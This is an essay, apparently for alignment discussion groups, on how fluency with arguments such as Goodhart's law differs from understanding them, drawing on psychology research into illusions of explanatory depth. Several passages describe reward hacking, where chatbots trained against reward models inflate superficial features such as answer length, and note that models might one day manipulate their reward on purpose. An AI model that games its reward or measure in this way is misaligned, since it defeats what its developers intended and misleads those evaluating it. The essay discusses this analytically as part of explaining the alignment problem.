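# When alignment discussion groups mistake shared fluency with a concept for understanding

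## What is the difference between talking fluently about an alignment argument and understanding it?

Alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of the discussion in reading groups, courses, internet forums and research teams consists of arguments, because some of the systems being discussed are more capable than any that exist. Members of a group read the same texts and pick up the same terms and examples. After a few months they talk fluently, and a listener will find it hard to tell who could reconstruct an argument they all cite and who can only repeat it.

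Fluency means being able to use a term or repeat an argument smoothly and in the right places. Understanding means being able to explain the idea, make predictions from it and say what would change under different conditions. The sense of understanding is the feeling of having grasped something, which may not match what the person can do.

This definition of understanding follows the philosopher of science Petri Ylikoski. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009), he adopts Wittgenstein's view that understanding is an ability, not an experience or a moment of insight. A person who understands something knows how its parts and circumstances depend on each other, and shows this knowledge by making correct inferences, many of them about what would happen if something were different. Someone who understands a device can intervene on it by controlling it, repairing it when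 it fails, or perhaps building another. When nobody can intervene, because the matter is in the past or out of reach, the person can still predict what would happen in real and imagined circumstances. They can also explain, which for Ylikoski means answering questions about why something happened and what would have happened otherwise. Science demands explanation in particular, because a person with tacit skill may intervene and predict quite well without being able to state any principle.

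Understanding comes in degrees. A person who can repair more failures and answer more varied questions understands an argument better. So it is usually more useful to ask what a member understands about an argument than whether they understand it.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is an ability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists this view beside others that tie understanding to explanation, to knowledge of causes or to well-connected knowledge. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts fit together, and that this model makes competence possible. Ylikoski allows that a mental model may be among the causes of understanding, but he thinks people judge the model by the performance and not the other way around. The dispute has limited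 practical importance for a discussion group, because both sides would use much the same tests. They would ask someone to state the principle, answer a counterfactual and work through a hard case. Queloz and Beckmann stress that a good record on familiar questions is weak evidence of understanding, since two people with the same record may respond very differently to a new question.

Queloz and Beckmann also argue that people value short principles so highly because they need to find out quickly whom to trust and learn from, and so prize understanding that can be shown in a few sentences. An expert who has reduced a subject to a principle can show understanding this way, but a beginner can memorize the same principle in an afternoon, after which stating it no longer distinguishes the expert from the beginner.

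The beginner may well have started to feel that they understood when they learned the principle, so they need not be pretending. In Ylikoski's view, that feeling is a useful signal that sometimes occurs at the wrong time. It gives people the confidence to try things, and its absence warns them away. Most importantly, it lets them stop looking for more information, which they need to do because nobody has time to understand anything completely. But the feeling gives no direct access to the knowledge behind it, and either the feeling or the understanding can occur without the other. Ylikoski argues that this is true of scientists too. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) calls the habit of treating feelings of certainty as accurate signals "naïve metacognition".

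The feeling of understanding is a problem for a group because members who have it stop asking questions, including the one that would have dispelled it. Ylikoski describes one way this feeling can come too early. When people find a category for a surprising observation, their confidence returns, and they can mistake that for insight. Saying "That's just Goodhart" about a puzzling result can have this effect.

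### Goodhart's law, repeated and understood

The example from here on is Goodhart's law, the principle that when people optimize a measure, it stops tracking what they wanted to measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appeared in a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. People in alignment usually call the measure a proxy, because it stands in for a goal that nobody can measure directly.

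LessWrong, an internet forum where much alignment discussion takes place, has a wiki page, *Goodhart's Law*, with the usual example of a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it produced and made a great many tiny ones. The page also says that if a powerful AI optimizes a proxy for what humans care about, the proxy will break down. *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay on alignment research, uses a nail factory instead. When planners rewarded the number of nails, they got something like thumbtacks, and when they rewarded total weight, they got lumps of steel. A member who recites Goodhart's law, tells one of these stories and adds the sentence about AI has said nothing wrong, but could have learned to do so in about a minute.

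Suppose somebody gives the group a case in which developers train a chatbot against a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers in place of human raters. Raters like informative answers, which tend to be long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how the reward model may come to use length as a sign of quality, so that training against it produces longer answers that are no better.

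A member who understands Goodhart's law can predict what happens when a model is trained to maximize a score. The score and the quality of the work should rise together at first and diverge later. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this pattern in current AI training, where a high score reflects real quality early on but mostly superficial features later. Someone who knows only the maxim might well expect the measure to fail as soon as it becomes a target.

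The same member can also say which repairs would work. Deducting points for long answers would deal with length, but not with other features that tend to accompany informative answers, such as headings or a confident tone, and further training would probably inflate one of those next. The right repair depends on why the measure failed, which the maxim doesn't help identify. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people often understand such failures poorly, partly because the terms are ambiguous. They distinguish four mechanisms. In the "regressional" kind, whoever selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors; *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. In the "extremal" kind, selection pushes the measure to values so unusual that the old relationship no longer holds. In the "causal"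 kind, the intervention itself changes the relationship. For example, someone who relies on a model of wind speeds and builds many windmills in one place will alter the wind. In the "adversarial" kind, other people exploit the measure. In one story, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them.

A quick way to separate these cases is to ask whether a more accurate measure would have helped. It would have helped the basketball team, whose coach could also have measured shooting. It would not have helped the windmill builders, since Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this kind of failure can happen without any uncertainty or mistake about how things stood beforehand. Nor would it have helped with the cobras, which the authorities may have counted perfectly. The Soviet factories resemble the cobras because in both cases people with their own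 interests gamed a reward. A member who knows the law only through the factories will look for cheating in the case of the long answers, where there may be none.

Finally, a member who understands the law can say where it stops applying. Tall players are generally better at basketball, so a team chosen for height should still beat one chosen at random, even if its players are less exceptional in skill than in height. The maxim is too strong here because height is still a useful measure, though less informative among the tallest players. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* likewise limits its own results, warning that they might not hold for models that can manipulate their reward on purpose, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

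### What a group can agree on

The wiki's sentence about a powerful AI is the short form of an argument. Written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers cannot write down everything people care about, so they train an AI system on a proxy for it.
2. The proxy and what people care about go together in ordinary cases, but not in all cases.
3. A powerful system that maximizes the proxy will reach cases in which they come apart.
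4. In those cases, a very high score on the proxy goes with an outcome that people would find worthless or worse.
5. Therefore, a powerful system that maximizes the proxy will bring about an outcome that people would find worthless or worse.

Suppose everyone in a reading group agrees with "the Goodhart argument". They may agree on its wording, on what it means, on whether its conclusion follows from its premises, or on whether its conclusion is true. Agreement on any one of these does not imply agreement on the others.

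Agreeing on an argument's wording is easier than agreeing on its meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists bias and interpretability among the core terms that AI researchers use in several, partly incompatible senses. The wiki's "break down" is ambiguous in the same way, on a smaller scale. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak case, in which further optimization of the proxy is useless, from a strong case, in which it does harm. Two members can agree that "the proxy will break down" while one means that further optimization will be useless and the other means that it will do harm.

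Once members have settled what the words mean, they can ask whether the argument is valid. The conclusion does not follow from steps 1 to 3 alone, because all three could be true of a system that pushes its proxy until more effort gains nothing and leaves the world otherwise much as it was. Step 4 closes this gap. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats the step as an assumption on which a core argument for the danger of AI relies: if an accurate description of human values is altered and the world is optimized for the altered version, the result will not be valuable by the original standard. The short form of the argument omits this assumption, so a member who has learned only that form has no way to tell that anything is missing.

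A person can also understand the argument, grant that it is valid, and still reject it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a simple model to show that whether optimizing a measure does harm depends on the kind of error in the measure. When very large errors are rare enough, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. A member who knows this may accept steps 1 to 3 but doubt step 4 for a particular proxy, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that the harmful form may apply to nearly any algorithm operating in a complex environment that it changes. Another member may reject step 3 because they think developers could build systems that do not maximize anything. A group that concludes from either objection that the member doesn't understand the argument has confused understanding with agreement.

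The opposite confusion, mistaking belief in a conclusion for understanding of the argument, is harder to notice in oneself. A member may believe the conclusion because people she respects believe it, without being able to say what step 4 is for. Ylikoski suggests that people who do not separate their confidence that a hypothesis is true from the understanding it gives them may think they understand because they are so sure. Two members can also agree on a conclusion but have entirely different arguments for it. Ben Pace's LessWrong post *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* (2018) gives the example of two people who exchange evidence until they agree on a date for advanced AI, but have wholly different accounts of what will bring it about.

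Understanding an argument about AI training is different from understanding AI training itself. Ylikoski holds that a person shows understanding of a theory by drawing the right inferences from it and knowing which problems it can handle, which is possible even if everyone thinks the theory is false. A person shows understanding of the phenomenon by predicting it correctly and intervening on it successfully. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), on learning from explainer videos, instead counts a learner who has correctly grasped a mistaken explanation as having an illusion of understanding. Ylikoski's description seems more useful for a group, because a member who has followed a bad explanation needs a better one, while a member who has not followed a good one needs a different kind of help.

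### Yudkowsky's early posts

The worry that people may only be repeating words is old in this community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays supplied much of LessWrong's vocabulary, described it in August 2007 in *Guessing the Teacher's Password*. In his example, a teacher asks the class why a metal plate beside a radiator is warmer on the far side. A student who has heard the teacher talk about conduction, convection and radiant heat all term offers, "maybe because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky objects that the student has no hypothesis, only a guess at the phrase the teacher will reward. Applying the idea would have exposed the problem immediately, because heat conduction gives no reason to expect the far side to be warmer. A student who has no name for the process, but pictures something flowing and holds a match near the plate to find out where the heat goes, is better off. In Ylikoski's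 language, that student has begun to predict and intervene.

The first comment under the post offered a more innocent explanation. People learn a language by copying others, and a teacher may supply a word first and its meaning later. This seems right but incomplete. New members of a reading group have to start saying "Goodhart" before they can do much with the concept, and many will become fluent on the way to understanding it. Yudkowsky himself allows that the phrase may be a first step, as long as the student doesn't think the task was to find a phrase.

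Two months later Yudkowsky described the same thing from the teacher's side, in *Double Illusion of Transparency* (2007). In 2002 he had been telling people in an online chat channel that Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, was "the secret of the universe", and one enthusiastic listener began repeating this. When Yudkowsky tried to clear up a sticking point with him in private, he found that the man could not use the theorem to work out how likely a yellow fruit is to be a banana, and kept confusing this with how likely a banana is to be yellow. Yudkowsky had read that students repeat a teacher's words to get good grades, but he was not grading anyone, so he had taken the repetition as proof of understanding. Neither man was deceiving the other, but this is a single case, recalled by the teacher five years later, so it doesn't show how often such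 things happen in alignment groups.

A group can make fluency without understanding more likely through what it rewards. *The natural state is Goodhart*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that using Bayesian words makes nobody a better Bayesian reasoner, and that many of the mannerisms the community treats as marks of belonging track something other than truth. When a group rewards fluency as a sign of understanding, its members have a reason to become fluent whether or not they understand. A similar problem arises when AI developers use AI models to judge the work of other models. According to *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026), such a judge can come to reward fluent output over successful output unless its designers tie its standards to records of which attempts succeeded. Discussion groups seldom keep any such record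 of their members' understanding. A reading group at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, linked to Yudkowsky's password post when it announced a meeting in February 2026. Its members will know the warning, but they can repeat "that's just a password" as easily as "that's just Goodhart" without understanding either.

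## How much do people overrate what they can explain or argue?

It takes experiments to find out how common it is to repeat that Bayes's theorem is the secret of the universe without being able to apply it to something as ordinary as a banana. Psychologists have run many since 2002, when Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University published *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain how something works.

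Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes the training, which used words and pictures to show what somebody at levels 1, 4 and 7 could say about a crossbow. Participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that they then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these items. After each explanation, they rated again how well they had understood the item at the start. Next they answered a diagnostic question, one that experts consider central to how the item works, and gave another rating. Finally, they read a short expert explanation and rated their initial understanding again in light of it.

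The order of the tasks matters. Writing an explanation exposes the gaps a person notices when they can't produce the next sentence. A diagnostic question can then expose gaps they skipped without noticing, and the expert's version shows how much a full answer would have contained. According to Ylikoski's summary, participants' ratings fell strongly each time they re-rated their understanding, and many were surprised or even shocked by their own ignorance. The first group had only 16 Yale students, according to the encyclopedia article *Illusion of explanatory depth*, but other researchers have since found the same drop in children, and in adults who explained political policies, economic and historical issues, and mental disorders.

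People might rate themselves lower the second time on anything. To check this, Rozenblit and Keil repeated the exercise with facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and narratives such as movie plots. These ratings fell little or not at all. People who think they know the capital of Peru or can retell a movie are usually right. General overconfidence would have lowered these ratings too.

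Wilson mentions another rival explanation, regression to the mean. If people's first ratings contain random error, the most extreme ones will tend to move toward the average when people rate again. But this should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it doesn't easily explain why a whole group's average falls. Wilson also had people do the procedure twice, a week apart. Their ratings stayed partly lowered over the week, even for devices they had not seen before, and explaining lowered them again in the second session.

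A more awkward possibility is that participants change their minds about what the question means. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. A participant who first rates their ability to use a can opener, and then finds that the experimenter wants the mechanism, will lower the rating without having been wrong about what they knew. The crossbow training should have prevented some of this, though probably not all. For a discussion group, it makes little practical difference. A member who is asked "Do you understand Goodhart's law?" may think the question is about using the phrase in conversation, and truthfully answer yes.

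### Causes within one person

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes, all of which can affect someone who is alone. One is that people confuse what they remember with what they can work out by looking at the object in front of them. Anyone looking at a bicycle can see how the chain joins the pedals to the wheel, and may think they remembered it. Alignment arguments have no visible parts, but a member who discusses one with the essay open on a laptop may likewise be rating how well they can explain it with the essay's help.

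People also confuse levels of explanation. Someone can know that the brakes stop a car without knowing how the brake lines and pads make the brakes work, or how the pads themselves work. Understanding one level brings a rush of insight, and the person then assumes that they also understand the levels below. Someone who realizes that a measure is only a stand-in for a goal has had a real insight, but they may not yet understand Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms, which are one level down.

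The third cause is that explanations have no obvious end. A person can check in a second whether they know the capital of Peru, because they know what an answer looks like. A member asked why a powerful system would push its proxy to harmful extremes could stop after one sentence or talk for an hour, so they have no quick way to check beforehand whether they can explain it.

Finally, people rarely give explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from. This applies to discussion groups too, because although members talk about arguments all evening, they mostly cite them without explaining them. If someone says "That's just Goodhart" and everyone at the table nods, the speaker hasn't explained anything and hasn't learned whether they could.

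The drop in ratings is better established than any of these causes, which Rozenblit and Keil suggested as possible contributors. Psychologists have since proposed others, most notably Sloman and Rabb's proposal that people fail to separate what they know from what others know. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) found that people's explanations of devices stayed shallow even after a task meant to improve them.

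### From devices to arguments

Unlike an explanation of how a zipper works, an alignment argument has opponents, and the people who make it usually want others to accept its conclusion. Fisher and Keil ran the closest experiments to this situation in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, where they tested whether people also overrate how well they can justify a position.

Fisher and Keil recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first practiced scoring other people's arguments for nuclear power and against the atomic bombing of Japan, and those whose scores on the second set differed too much from the norm were dropped. This left 95 of 118 people in the main study (Study 1A). They rated how well they could justify their position on 20 controversial topics, spending less than six seconds on each on average, which is too fast to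 rehearse an argument. Then they wrote the best argument they could on four topics chosen at random from a list that included capital punishment, fracking and the existence of God. After writing each argument, they answered the original rating question again, with the same wording.

Their average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72. Fisher and Keil repeated the procedure with several changes, and the ratings fell every time:

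| What participants rated and wrote | People | Before writing | After writing | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for their own position (1A) | 95 | 4.40 | 3.72 | 0.68 |
| The same, rated as other online workers would score them (1C) | 85 | 4.08 | 3.35 | 0.73 |
| Lists of pros and cons (2A) | 54 | 3.78 | 2.86 | 0.92 |
| Own position, after recalling a time when careful thought paid off or intuition failed (2B) | 47 | 4.36 | 3.76 | 0.60 |
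| Own position, after recalling a time when intuition paid off or careful thought failed (2B) | 46 | 4.12 | 3.64 | 0.48 |
| Arguments for the opposing position (3A) | 68 | 3.78 | 3.06 | 0.72 |
| Own position, after first writing the opposing argument (3B) | 53 | 4.20 | 3.47 | 0.73 |

A drop of about 0.7 on a seven-point scale is modest. In Study 1A it was roughly half a standard deviation, so participants' ratings differed from one another by more than the typical person's rating fell. The drop's consistency is more impressive than its size, since it didn't change significantly when people were put in a reflective mood or when they were asked for pros and cons, which removes the pressure to win.

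All of these figures compare one self-rating with another. Measuring a calibration gap, the difference between how well people think they do and how well they actually do, requires someone else to score the arguments. In Study 1B, 27 new participants scored 36 of the arguments, with at least seven judges for each. The judges gave an average score of 3.31, while the writers had given themselves 4.03. The writers had rated themselves after writing, so the exercise had not stopped them from overrating their arguments.

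The judges, however, were non-experts from the same pool as the writers, and a reader who favors capital punishment may well score an argument against it harshly. When Fisher and Keil asked people in Study 1C to predict the score that other online workers would give, the average prediction after writing was 3.35, very close to the judges' 3.31. The match may be a coincidence, since the two averages are for different people's arguments. But some of the gap in Study 1B may reflect what writers thought they were rating, so a group running a similar exercise should tell its members whose verdict they are predicting.

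The result about caring seems to me the most uncomfortable for people who discuss alignment, many of whom came to the subject because it worries them.

Participants who cared more about the topics rated themselves higher, before writing (a correlation of .45, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and after (.38). The judges did not find their arguments better. The correlation between caring and the judges' scores was .12, which Fisher and Keil could not distinguish from zero, although 36 arguments are too few to rule out a modest link.

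When people argued for the position they rejected, or wrote out the opposing argument before rating their own, the correlation between how much they cared and how highly they first rated themselves fell to about .15. The correlation with their ratings after writing also fell, to about .2, but that change was small enough to be chance. Ratings still dropped as much as before once people had written their arguments. So a group that has its members argue the opposing case may stop the most committed from rating themselves above everyone else, but it should still expect everyone to overrate what they can do.

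Fernbach and colleagues found that people lowered their ratings after explaining how a policy would work, but not after giving reasons for their position on it. This seems to conflict with the findings above. Fisher and Keil suggest, as a guess for others to test, that the topics made the difference. Fernbach's topics were technical, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. People may overrate their grasp of the mechanism on technical topics, and their ability to argue on familiar issues without a clear mechanism.

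### Does studying the subject help?

Most of these participants had never studied the topics they were asked about. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), the same two psychologists again had people rate their ability to explain topics, explain them, and re-rate themselves, this time comparing topics from the field they had studied at college with topics they knew from ordinary exposure. People with more education overrated their ability to explain topics from their own field, but judged it quite accurately for the merely familiar ones.

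Fisher and Keil traced this overconfidence to forgetting. Graduates remember having understood the material but don't notice how much of the detail they have lost. Yudkowsky described a different cause, since the student with the password never understood the material at all. A member who worked carefully through the four kinds of Goodhart failure two years ago may now remember only the name, the cobras and having once followed the argument. If asked whether they ever understood it, they would honestly say yes. But a researcher who uses an argument every week has more chances to find the holes in their understanding than a graduate recalling a college major from years ago.

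### Are researchers any different?

Ylikoski argues that working scientists are prone to the illusion too. They have the same minds as everyone else, and most of what sets science apart, such as its instruments and standards of evidence, has little to do with judging explanations. Journals tell contributors how to present data and methods, but not how to present an explanation, which often ends up only partly stated in the discussion section. Scientists at the edge of their field also have no correct expert explanation to compare with their own, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did at the end. They rely on colleagues in other specialties, whose competence they cannot test and who have reasons to exaggerate it. And they choose what to work on by betting on what a theory might one day explain, which nobody can check yet.

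Ylikoski also lists ways a researcher's sense of understanding could go wrong, some of which have obvious counterparts in alignment. Researchers may call an explanation powerful because it is easy to use, accurate, precise, or robust to changes in background conditions, without noticing which they mean. "That's just Goodhart" is extremely easy to use but not at all precise. Their reasoning may also be circular. If a member defines a powerful system as one that pushes its proxy to extremes, step 3 of the Goodhart argument, that a powerful system will reach cases where the proxy and people's real concerns diverge, looks almost self-evident. The real question is then whether developers will build systems of that kind. Ylikoski also warns against "explanatory fishing", in which scientists collect facts about how something came about in the hope that the facts will explain something, without saying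 what.

These hypotheses are plausible, but Ylikoski presents them only as hypotheses. He reports finding little relevant research, doesn't estimate how strong any of the influences are, and allows that some might lead scientists to underrate their understanding. Keil (2010) wrote similarly in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists "may not be so different" from laypeople, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on one another's understanding.

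In a more recent essay, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) make the bolder claim that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. Their main example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and which nearly every scientist uses. They discuss it alongside Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the whole. In Canada in the 1970s, French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking ones both in Quebec and in the other provinces, yet fewer in the country overall. This happened because families in Quebec were smaller in both language groups, and 85 percent of French-speaking families lived there.

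In the 1690s, Isaac Newton was asked which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He calculated the answer correctly, but his explanation of it would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Anyone who checked only his answer would have missed the flaw in his explanation.

Such cases show that experts can misunderstand familiar things, but not how often they do. Shiffrin and colleagues say that even statistically sophisticated researchers overrate their grasp of regression, but they are reporting their own experience. In reply, Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that all scientific explanations are incomplete and questions whether this means that scientists generally suffer from illusions. Heck has a point, since an illusion requires a belief that goes beyond the ability, and a scientist who regards every theory as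 provisional knows that the explanation has gaps. One of Shiffrin and colleagues' own examples supports him, since the scientists who model airplane wings admit that they do not understand their models well enough to explain them. But a scientist can easily accept that theories are provisional without knowing which step of a particular explanation they would fail to produce, which is what Rozenblit and Keil's participants misjudged. To settle the matter for scientists, a study would need to have them rate, explain and re-rate arguments from their own current work.

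### What carries over to alignment arguments

None of these experiments used alignment arguments, which share features with both kinds of material that Rozenblit, Fisher and Keil used. The Goodhart argument describes a mechanism, as an explanation of a zipper does. It also supports a conclusion that people care about and defend, as they do their positions on capital punishment. If Fisher and Keil are right about why their results differ from Fernbach's, a group member could overrate how well they understand the mechanism, how well they can defend the conclusion, or both.

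An alignment argument is harder to check than an explanation of how a zipper works. A group can ask a diagnostic question about the argument's logic, such as what step 4 is for, or about a chatbot that somebody has trained. But members can't look up how a system that nobody has built will behave, so for part of the argument they have no expert explanation to compare with their own. They may therefore stay overconfident for longer than people who can take apart the device they are explaining.

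Members of a reading group choose to read and argue about their subject regularly, while most of Fisher and Keil's participants had probably never written out a case for or against fracking. That practice may improve both their arguments and their judgment of them, but the results on people's own fields of study are a reason not to count on better judgment. The size of the drop is even less likely to carry over to a reading group, because it depends on the topics, the training and the people, so subtracting 0.7 from members' self-ratings would not reliably correct them.

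The contrast between explanations and other kinds of knowledge is probably the most useful finding here, because discussions of alignment mix the two. Much of a member's fluency in Goodhart's law consists of facts and stories, such as the wording of the maxim, the economist's name and the factory that made tiny shoes. People judge their knowledge of such things fairly well, so a member who feels sure they can tell the factory story is very likely right. It would be a mistake to take that confidence as evidence that they also understand the argument.

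## Why can other people's knowledge feel like one's own?

People who read alignment essays alone can mistake what is on the screen for what they remember. In a group, they can also mistake what other members know for their own knowledge. Psychologists call this the community-of-knowledge effect. People rate their own understanding of something higher when they hear that others understand it. Steven Sloman of Brown University and Nathaniel Rabb published the first evidence for it in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), which reports four online experiments with nearly 700 participants.

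Sloman and Rabb invented natural phenomena, such as helium rain and humming stalactites, so that nobody could know anything about them beforehand. One news item described a rock that resembles calcite but glows without any source of light. In one version, the scientists who found the rock fully understood how it worked, and in another they did not understand it yet. Neither version explained why the rock glows. Participants then rated their own understanding on a scale from 1 to 7.

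In Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), the 69 people in the first experiment rated their own understanding at 2.42 on average when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they did not. Both averages are appropriately low. The difference of 0.63 shrank to 0.30 in the second experiment and 0.20 in the fourth, so the effect is consistent but small. The averages also don't show how many people it affects. A difference of 0.30 could appear if everyone's rating rose by 0.30, or if one person in ten gave a rating three points higher and the rest didn't change.

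People might be embarrassed to admit that they don't understand something that others do. Or they might hear "How well do you understand this?" as "How understandable is this?" In the third experiment, Sloman and Rabb therefore presented some phenomena as easy to understand and others as hard, and had the 244 participants rate understandability separately. People should be less embarrassed about not understanding hard phenomena, but the effect was just as strong for those. In the fourth experiment, they shortened the descriptions and reminded 257 people that a description is not an explanation, in case readers had mistaken the news item for one. A difference remained, at 2.10 against 1.90.

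That last worry may not be fully resolved. Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, repeated the experiment with 291 online workers, using the humming stalactites and a desert stone that melts in water, and found the effect again. Participants also reported having received more of an explanation when the scientists understood the phenomenon, though nobody had received one. Jones and Haga count this against a misreading, because people who mistook the description for an explanation should have done so in both versions. But only one version said that scientists had "thoroughly explained" the phenomenon, and a hurried reader could take those words to mean that the text included the explanation.

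Jones and Haga then tested the effect in a setting where it could cause harm. They had 396 people read about a court hearing in which a forensic evaluator had used "Cognitive Intent Imaging", an invented method for assessing a defendant's state of mind. When the evaluator understood the method, participants rated their own understanding at 2.07 on a five-point scale, against 1.52 when the evaluator did not. They also thought they could explain it better (1.88 against 1.50) and gave it more weight as evidence (40 against 23 on a scale from 0 to 100). Participants had good reason to give more weight to a method its user understood, but the evaluator's understanding gave them no reason to think they could explain the method themselves.

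### Knowledge within reach

In their second experiment, Sloman and Rabb added a version in which the scientists understood the phenomenon but could not share their explanation because it was a government secret. The 106 participants rated their own understanding at an average of 1.93 when the scientists understood and could talk, 1.77 when they understood but could not talk, and 1.63 when they did not understand. Sloman and Rabb conclude that the effect occurs only when people seem to have access to the explanation.

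It seems safe to conclude that access matters, but less safe to conclude that the effect disappears without it. The average rating for secret knowledge lies about halfway between the other two, as one would expect if secrecy weakened the effect without removing it, and an experiment with 106 people can easily miss a difference of 0.14.

Research on internet use supports the same conclusion. *Too humble for words* reports that when people have internet access, they think they could answer more factual questions without it. They also rate their own understanding of psychiatric disorders higher if they believe society understands those disorders.

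*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture* (Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, 2020) offers a possible explanation. A person's mental model of something complicated, such as climate change, leaves out most of the mechanism and instead contains markers that more information exists outside the person's head. These markers save effort and let groups do things that no member could fully explain, such as sending a person to the moon. But someone who consults the model to judge their own understanding may mistake a marker for the missing information. Similarly, a member of a discussion group may remember every step of the Goodhart argument except step 4, that a very high score on the proxy goes with a worthless or worse outcome. In place of that step, the member has only a marker that an essay covers it, and the argument feels complete because the essay is a click away.

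*Too humble for words* suggests that this confusion probably causes the illusion of explanatory depth in general. On this account, people overrate their understanding of zippers because they are vaguely aware that somebody knows how zippers work. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the causes Rozenblit and Keil proposed, such as never having tried to explain the thing, would mislead a person even if nobody else knew anything about it.

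### Borrowing understanding, or losing it

*How others drive our sense of understanding of policies* (Rabb, Han and Sloman, 2020) extended the effect to political issues such as climate change in five experiments with 1,767 people. The effect appeared regardless of party and persisted despite several attempts to eliminate it. People's attitudes to the policies varied with their ideology and with how well they felt they understood the policies, but not with how much they knew. The more people overestimated their knowledge, the more extreme their positions tended to be.

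Fullerton and colleagues tested the effect in China. They thought a more collectivist culture might strengthen it, because people think more collectively, or weaken it, because they are more aware of doing so. The effect was similar in size to the American one, but they note that only a direct comparison of the two countries could show whether culture makes a difference.

Sloman and Rabb had compared ratings from people told that experts understood a phenomenon with ratings from people told that experts did not. A difference between the two could mean that hearing experts understand raises people's ratings or that hearing they don't lowers them. To find out, Fullerton and colleagues added a neutral version that didn't mention whether anybody understood. They expected it to produce the same ratings as saying that experts did not understand, since nobody can explain a newly discovered phenomenon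 until someone works it out.

The average when the text was silent was closer to the average when experts understood. Among the 213 students whose answers the researchers kept, the averages were 2.88 when experts understood, 2.78 when the text was silent and 2.60 when experts did not understand. Only the drop when experts did not understand was too large to put down to chance. The data were noisy. Students answered much faster than the researchers had hoped, and for helium rain the average was lowest when scientists understood it. Fullerton and colleagues rightly said they could not rule out a rise when experts understood.

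*The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect*, a larger replication, considerably weakens the original claim that other people's understanding makes one's own feel greater. It describes three experiments with 1,080 people, covering both policies and invented phenomena, again with a neutral version that said nothing about experts. In all three, people rated their own understanding lower when experts did not understand, but no higher when experts understood than in the neutral version. Only the drop in felt understanding replicated, which the paper's subtitle calls "a contagious sense of incomprehension".

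Whether people are borrowing understanding from experts depends on why they feel they understand less after hearing that experts are baffled. They may assume that somebody understands a phenomenon unless they hear otherwise. If so, they already count the experts' knowledge as their own in the neutral version, so hearing that experts understand adds nothing, while hearing that they don't removes the borrowed understanding. But people might not be borrowing anything. A participant may have a vague guess about why a rock would glow, and learning that geologists are baffled is a good reason to think the guess is wrong.

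The results for secret knowledge help to choose between these accounts. Laypeople have reason to doubt their guess about a rock if geologists are baffled by it, but not if geologists understand it and may not talk about it. If participants had only revised a guess, they should have rated their understanding as highly when the explanation was secret as when it was public. They rated it lower, which fits better with borrowing. But this was one small experiment, and secrecy may itself suggest that a rock is stranger than it looks. A study with both a secret and a neutral version would be better evidence than a study with only one of them.

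### Chatbots as a second source

An AI chatbot is always available and will explain almost anything. If access to knowledge inflates people's sense of understanding, a chatbot should inflate it too, and there is some evidence that it does.

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, gave 102 university students four questions like the one about zippers. One group put the questions to a customized version of ChatGPT, which returned explanations the researchers had prepared. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a control group read nothing. All the students rated how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated what they had written.

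Ratings fell as usual, but the drop in the chatbot group was 0.54 points larger than among students who had read the same texts and 0.90 points larger than among those who had read nothing. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the experiment, reports that the chatbot group's explanations were also shorter and less accurate than those of the students who had only read the texts.

Both groups received the same words, so the chatbot cannot have made its users overconfident by explaining things better. But only the chatbot's users knew where the text came from and had asked for it. Access to a knowledgeable source could account for their high expectations, but not obviously for their worse explanations. Perhaps students skim an answer they have requested more than a text they have been assigned, and so remember less of it. If so, the chatbot group's overconfidence was partly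 due to poor reading, not only to borrowed understanding.

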